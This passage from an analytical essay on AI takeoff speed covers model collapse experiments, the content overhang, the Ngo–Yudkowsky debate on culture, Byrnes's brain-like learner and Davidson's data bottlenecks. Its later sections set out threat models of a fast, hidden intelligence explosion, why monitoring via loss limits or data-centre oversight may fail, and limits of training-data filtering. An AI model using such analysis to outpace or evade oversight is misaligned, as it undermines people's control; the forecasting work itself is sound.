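When people know the rules, simulation can do more than Reed allows. Engineers can test a circuit in software before they build it, because they know the equations that govern it. An AI can also prepare for opponents it has never met, as AlphaGo Zero did before it won 100 games in a row against the earlier AlphaGo. But the rules of Go alone determine which moves are good, and no such rules determine what customers will buy. Reed's argument is therefore strongest for skills such as selling, managing and negotiating, and weakest for engineering.

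Some abilities also carry over from one task to another. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing a mistake and trying something else are useful in both algebra and accounting. The jump from 2.5 to 41.3 percent on freelance projects may partly reflect such transfer, but companies also spent that year buying examples of professional work, so the score alone isn't clear evidence of it. There is also evidence against broad transfer, since some of the best general models did no better than guessing at judging which AI safety proposals were worth pursuing.

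A fast enough learner might not need to practice in advance. It could learn from its mistakes in the first week of a job, as a capable new employee does. Reed replies that nobody could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Researchers can, however, test how quickly a model learns games or programming languages invented for the test. Since Reed's essay came out in May 2026, the newest models have learned one board game over ten plays almost as well as people do. That is still far from learning to run a company, and a learning method that works on invented games might fail when applied to dealing with customers.

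Many copies of an AI can also practice at once. If 10,000 copies each worked for a day and pooled what they learned, they would gain about 27 years of experience. But they couldn't speed up the events they were studying. The trial of fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome, for example, needed 12 weeks of treatment, however many people were studying it.

### Models that learn from their own writing

A model short of material could write its own and train on that. Without any check, this usually makes it worse, a problem known as model collapse. Suppose a word appears once in a text of 30,000 words, and a model that has learned the frequencies perfectly writes a new text of the same length. The chance that the word is missing from the new text is

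(1 − 1/30,000)^30,000 ≈ 37 percent

A model trained only on the new text can't bring the word back, and at each further generation more rare words disappear by chance.

In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) tested this with simple models that predict each word from the previous two. Le trained the first model on 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, and each later one on a text of the same size written partly or entirely by the previous model. The table shows the results after 12 generations. "Rare" means outside the 1,000 most common words, and perplexity is measured on human text.

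| Training text | Rare words kept | Growth in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| All written by the previous model | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier texts kept and added to | 100% | 1.3 times |

A pretrained neural network with 125 million parameters degraded less, because each generation started from the same pretrained parameters. After ten generations on model-written text alone, it kept 59 percent of its rare words, but its perplexity rose from 47 to 102. These models are tiny, and AI companies usually keep their human text, so the figures are better evidence of how collapse works than of how likely it is in practice.

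Filtering can make things worse if it keeps the wrong text. When Le kept only the half of the neural network's output to which the network assigned the highest probability, just 5 percent of the rare words remained, compared with 57 percent for a random half. Likely text contains fewer rare words, so the filter removed the text that was most important to keep.

A checker that tests whether an answer is true adds information the model didn't have. Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time, and a checker accepts every right answer and 2 percent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

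0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.02) ≈ 96 percent

When a model trains on the answers a checker has accepted, it learns from much better material than it usually writes. AlphaGo Zero could likewise learn entirely from its own games because the rules decided who had won. Le didn't test this kind of checking but cites earlier studies in which it prevented collapse. Le also cites evidence that a checker can raise a model only to the checker's own level, and that repeatedly selecting answers makes them less varied even when they stay correct. Yue and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in models that practiced mathematics.

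Unlike a correct proof, a person's address can also stop being true, so somebody has to keep checking it. Le trained the neural network on facts about 2,000 invented people, 40 percent of whom moved to another city between one generation and the next. With 30 percent fresh text, 21 percent of the time models that inherited their predecessor's parameters named a city where the person no longer lived.

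## What reading means for the speed of an AI takeoff

Bostrom's story is frightening because it leaves so little time to react. Few people are watching the machine, and when it finishes reading the library, everyone around it still thinks it is as harmless as it was a month earlier.

### The reading comes first

Members of Grace's 2014 reading group raised an objection that has held up well. One asked why anyone would have a human-level AI that could read very fast but hadn't already read most of the internet on its way to human level. Reading takes few resources and makes a system better, so developers would have used it while the system was still stupid. An AI can use up the content overhang only once, so it would be mostly gone by the time the system could do much harm.

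The group considered two replies. The first is that a system below human level might be unable to read at all and then suddenly become able to, but then something other than the overhang has to explain the sudden change. The second is that a human-level AI might earn or steal resources that its developers couldn't afford. This second reply is more plausible for a few people in a basement than for a large project, which would already have the resources.

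Evidence from language models supports the objection. Their comprehension and knowledge improve together during pretraining, so by the time a model can read as well as an educated adult, it has already read much of what humans have written. Later gains can come with little further reading, as they did between GPT-4o and o3.

A small group can still acquire most human knowledge suddenly by downloading an open model, but the group gains no lead because everyone else can download the same model.

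Some overhang remains in private messages, in company records, and in books from which a better learner could get more than earlier models did.

### A jump in level or a rise in growth

Suppose an AI has an ability of 100 on some scale and improves by 10 percent a month. The table compares a one-time 50 percent jump in ability with a lasting rise in the growth rate to 20 percent a month.

| Months | No change | One-time jump | Faster growth |
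|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 6 | 177 | 266 | 299 |
| 12 | 314 | 471 | 892 |
| 24 | 985 | 1,477 | 7,950 |

The jump gives the AI a constant lead of about four months over where it would have been. In less than five months, faster growth puts the AI further ahead than the jump does, and the gap keeps widening.

A jump can lead to faster growth if it carries a system past some threshold, such as being able to do AI research. Forethought roughly estimates how much faster progress would be once a company's AIs working alone could make as much progress as its human researchers working alone. At that point, the AIs and humans together might do the work of ten times as many researchers. If about half of progress depends on such work and the rest on computing power, software would improve about three times (10^0.5) as fast, and AI overall about twice as fast. Bostrom's machine could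 cross this threshold by reading, but language models do most of their reading well before they get near it.

The recent record suggests that practice has done more than reading to speed up AI progress. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onward), the LessWrong user nostalgebraist finds, using a broad index of capability, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason through problems. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. To explain this, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, though many people credit AI agents helping with research. Each company's models improved at a roughly steady rate before and after their one speedup.

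Epoch AI also found that progress on three of the four measures it examined sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a test that gives models no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.

It is too early to say which kind of change OpenAI's recent fall in loss is. If gw is right that the company released two years of accumulated research at once, the loss curve should flatten again when that research runs out.

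### Whether culture made humans powerful

People who expect a sudden takeoff often point out that humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in a very short time by evolutionary standards, with brains much like those of their ancestors. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said he had found this argument fairly compelling until he looked at the details. He came to think that humanity's rise was partly due to culture, which AIs have from the start.

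In a written version of his case, Ngo notes that human and chimpanzee brains are very similar and that the two species separated fairly recently, so he doubts that humans evolved a radically different way of thinking. He says the gap in ability could instead come from humans' bigger brains, from small adaptations that help them learn from one another (infants pay close attention to speech, for example), and from growing up surrounded by what earlier generations worked out. An AI trained on human writing gets that accumulated knowledge at the beginning, so the knowledge can't be the source of a large gain later.

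*Continuing the takeoffs debate* summarizes a related argument by Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. Evolution didn't select for the ability to accumulate culture until late, so that ability could improve abruptly once selection for it began. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness from the start, so usefulness should improve more steadily. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* likewise attributes humans' sudden rise to causes specific to evolution.

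Yudkowsky replied that AIs will have advantages humans lacked. Nobody can enlarge a brain or join two together, but developers might be able to keep running more and more of an AI. He also argued that if culture turned out to be an unexpected threshold for humans, we should expect the history of AI to contain unexpected thresholds too, even if we can't name them. Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's document, suggested a lower error rate per step as one candidate. It could bring disproportionate gains in long tasks such as engineering or management, and AIs might then develop a "super-culture" that wouldn't work for humans.

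Ngo answered that people will do whatever AIs can't yet do, which should smooth out the effects of any threshold. Early humans had no such help, and he thinks they would have developed more gradually if another intelligent species had been around to teach them. Yudkowsky partly agreed, but took this as a reason to expect little effect on the economy until AI became powerful enough to do without humans altogether. If he is right, steady economic figures don't show that such AI is far off.

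Events since then favor Ngo on one point, his expectation that AIs would become superhuman at proving theorems while still a long way from general intelligence. Yudkowsky could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but he doubted that training could make an AI without much general intelligence better at science than a person of well below average ability. Claude has now helped prove the hypothesis, while the best model still does worse than a professional on most freelance projects. Mathematics may be unusual, though, because a computer can check the answers.

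Ngo's argument works best for AIs that learn from human writing gradually, as language models do. If someone built a new kind of learner that was already capable, ready-made human culture would speed its rise, because it could skip the centuries that people needed to produce that culture.

### A learner that hasn't read the library

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models will never become superintelligent. He expects a different kind of AI, built on a brain-like algorithm, that could go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in zero to two years. At the short end, it would become superintelligent within a single training run.

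Byrnes uses cryptocurrency to show how such an AI would fill gaps in its knowledge. If its training hadn't covered the subject, it would spend a day reading about it and trying out the code. Because it would think so fast, that day would be equivalent to months or years of study, and the AI would end up understanding the subject better than any human expert.

This is the strongest version of the argument from reading, because the 2014 objection doesn't refute it. The new AI wouldn't have to absorb the internet to reach human level, so much of the content overhang would remain for it to read. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance would be low, so takeoff could be fast even if nobody put more effort into AI research and the AI never improved its own design.

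The scenario depends on several assumptions, and a long comment below the essay disputes most of them.

**A simple algorithm is waiting to be found.** Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and, in his view, starts out knowing almost nothing. The same design learned farming, physics and computing without modification. One objection is that somebody would have found such a valuable algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that other simple ideas came late, such as wheels on suitcases. He also points out that the Riemann hypothesis might have had an elegant proof, even though nobody had proved it despite a million-dollar prize. The proof found in 2026, at least, wasn't simple. The commenter adds that making a simple idea work can take a long time. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but getting them this far took many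 years of research.

Byrnes didn't expect language models to be the first AIs to become superhuman. He expected them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming tools. Their role in the 2026 proofs is hard to reconcile with that. He could still be right that they won't pass his own test, which is to found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without any human help.

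Byrnes expects the new AI to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did, without relying on imitation. If it can't do anything impressive until it is nearly human-level, people will have little warning. The commenter replies that developers would combine early versions with language models, or train them to imitate people as well, because this would make them useful sooner. The new method would then first appear as an improvement to existing products, which would give people warning.

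**Byrnes guesses that getting from an unimpressive version of the AI to a superintelligent one would take 0 to 30 person-years of research.** *AI 2027*, a forecast in which language models lead to superintelligence, implies millions of person-years. Byrnes challenges people who expect a slower transition to say what would hold it up. The commenter answers that the first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and that reducing this to the brain's level would take a while. If so, a company with a huge cluster would automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

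**Human level is easy to pass.** Once the algorithm works, Byrnes says, developers can make the network larger, run it faster and copy it. The commenter uses Go to estimate how much computation this would take. Rank people by standard deviations above the average, so that about one in 44 is more than two above it. Strongly superhuman play might be at 7.5, so a skilled player at 2 has 5.5 to go. The commenter thinks each tenfold increase in computation added two to four standard deviations in Go, and estimates that the whole distance took 30 to 300 times as much. For AIs at the level of top human experts, the commenter expects only about 1.2 per tenfold increase. At that rate, the same distance would take

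10^(5.5/1.2) ≈ 38,000 times as much computation

Byrnes guesses that ten chips could train a human-level system in two weeks. If so, training a strongly superhuman one in the same time would take up to about 3,000 chips on the Go estimate and 380,000 on the slower estimate. A large AI company might quickly manage even the larger number, but a small group couldn't. The slower estimate therefore weakens Byrnes's claim about who could build a superintelligence more than his claim about how fast it could happen.

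**Reading and experimenting are enough to master a field.** Cryptocurrency is a favorable example because it is largely software and people argue about it online. Building a TEA laser would be harder to learn in a day. Byrnes points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, and he expects the AI to do the same. This would help the AI with manual skill, but it wouldn't make cells in a dish grow faster.

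### What happens when AIs run out of human data

Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models expect it to come from AIs automating AI research rather than from reading. The AIs would improve their own software faster and faster on roughly the same chips, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, a Forethought essay by Tom Davidson, considers three kinds of data shortage that might prevent this: too little data of a kind the AI already has (quantity), data that doesn't show a skill done well enough (quality), and no data on a skill at all (coverage).

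He thinks any of these could delay the automation of AI research, but he thinks quantity would matter little after that. Better software achieves the same ability with less computation and data. Researchers can also reuse the same data in successive experiments.

Quality is a more serious problem. Filtering out bad text and paying experts for examples both draw on skill people already have. Davidson uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data such methods can produce. To go beyond it, an AI has to produce better examples than any that exist, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time. This is possible, since people can already set and check problems they couldn't solve themselves, but it is harder.

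Davidson would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. Patel and Han's experiments allow a rough check. They found a 12-fold gain from better text and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, or about 3.6 and 1.9 doublings, for a total of 5.5. If text had improved half as fast, the same progress would have taken about 1.5 times as long, and if it hadn't improved at all, 2.9 times as long. It would have taken more than twice as long only if text had improved at less than a quarter of its actual rate.

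So Davidson's guess is reasonable if AIs can keep improving their data at a moderate pace, but too optimistic if they mostly can't. The check is crude because it covers only pretraining, and because "better text" in those experiments partly meant more text.

Models learned current methods from a mass of human writing, but no such mass exists for a method that an AI has just invented. Davidson calls this problem the paradigm tax. The AI may therefore understand its own invention less well than human researchers would, and it could fall back below human level at AI research just after reaching it. Davidson thinks AIs will eventually be better than people at learning new methods, because thousands of copies can practice at once.

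### Whether a slower explosion still speeds up

Davidson argues that these problems would slow every step of an explosion by about the same proportion, so each step would still be shorter than the one before. In his example, an AI with no shortage of data takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it and one more month to reach superintelligence. With the shortage, the same steps take six months and a month and a half.

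The argument depends on the handicap staying the same, as a less extreme example shows. Suppose each step would normally take 70 percent as long as the one before it. The table gives the length of each step in months.

| Step | No handicap | Constant handicap of 1.5 | Handicap that grows 1.5-fold each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
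| 4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 6.9 |

Progress still accelerates if the handicap stays constant, but slows down if it grows. In Davidson's example, however, progress would accelerate even with a growing handicap, because he assumes such a large speedup between the two steps.

The paradigm tax probably can't grow forever, because human writing loses relevance as methods change only until it has none left. A greater worry is that an AI can only improve its data if it can tell good examples from bad ones, which may get harder as the work gets more advanced. Similarly, a reader of the essay suggests that judging which research is worth doing as a field advances may require learning from very few examples, in which case progress might not accelerate until AIs learn about as efficiently as people. Davidson expects AIs to match human researchers before then by being stronger in other ways, while people continue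 to do the parts for which there is little data.

Limited computing power could also prevent acceleration. Some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so past progress may have depended on runs getting bigger, and runs mostly couldn't grow during a software explosion. In September, Davidson wrote that this could very plausibly block such an explosion. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) now judges the effect to be small, based on a guess about how AI companies measure their progress. He asks the companies to publish figures that would settle the question.

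### From AI research to everything else

An AI that was superhuman at AI research would still have to learn other work. Davidson expects it to have an efficient learning algorithm by then, and says that such algorithms work on new subjects even when trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn both. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the intelligence explosion.

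But companies might refuse to share the necessary data, even when sharing would make them all richer. In one of Davidson's examples, three sandwich companies each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, but the third company has become indispensable and takes $4 of that. Each company therefore does best by holding out while the others sell.

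Reed doubts that the learning algorithm would be good enough without much more contact with the world. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. He suspects that AI companies would first need months of this, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would add up to several years. The article also mentions self-driving cars, which took decades to develop because safety limited how fast they could learn on real roads.

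### How much warning there would be

If language models continue on their present course, the public will probably get years of warning, because companies sell each generation of models. A software explosion would give much less warning, because it could happen inside one company within months. Outsiders would have to rely on what the company measured and reported.

Pachocki has proposed pretraining loss as one such measure. Companies would agree on limits and promise not to pass each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but points out drawbacks, and Lorica describes two that Anthropic has raised. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Loss mainly reflects what a model gains from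 reading, so a limit based on it could miss dangerous gains from practice.

Byrnes expects essentially no warning. Two years before superintelligence, the new kind of AI would be obscure and less useful than a language model, and its developers might never release it as a product. Tests would also be less informative, because an AI that keeps learning could fail a test on a subject one day and master the subject the next. Byrnes thinks a group with a secret lead could deliberately slow down, but realistically by months at best.

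Estimates of how many groups could do it vary just as much. Only a few companies have enough chips for the largest language models or for a software explosion. Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the algorithm was known, which would make monitoring the big data centers almost useless. In Reed's view, people who own data have power, because if AI companies need records of real work to go further, a hospital or a manufacturer can refuse to supply them or set conditions. Reed also thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do in private.

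### Withholding dangerous text

The experiments with biological threats showed that filtering the training text can keep a model from learning dangerous facts, but not from using them once they are in its context. Filtering therefore protects best when the removed text is also hard to find.

Filtering training data would do even less against the AI Byrnes describes, because that AI would choose what to read after training. The dangerous text would have to be kept somewhere the AI couldn't reach. It is usually too late to keep it there once a paper is published, so the most practical time to withhold something is before publication.

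This also applies to AI research. If Davidson is right about the paradigm tax, models will be noticeably worse at using a new training method while little has been written about it. A company that kept such a method secret would slow other companies' AIs as well as their researchers. Its own AIs could still learn the method from its private records, so secrecy would help the company pull ahead.
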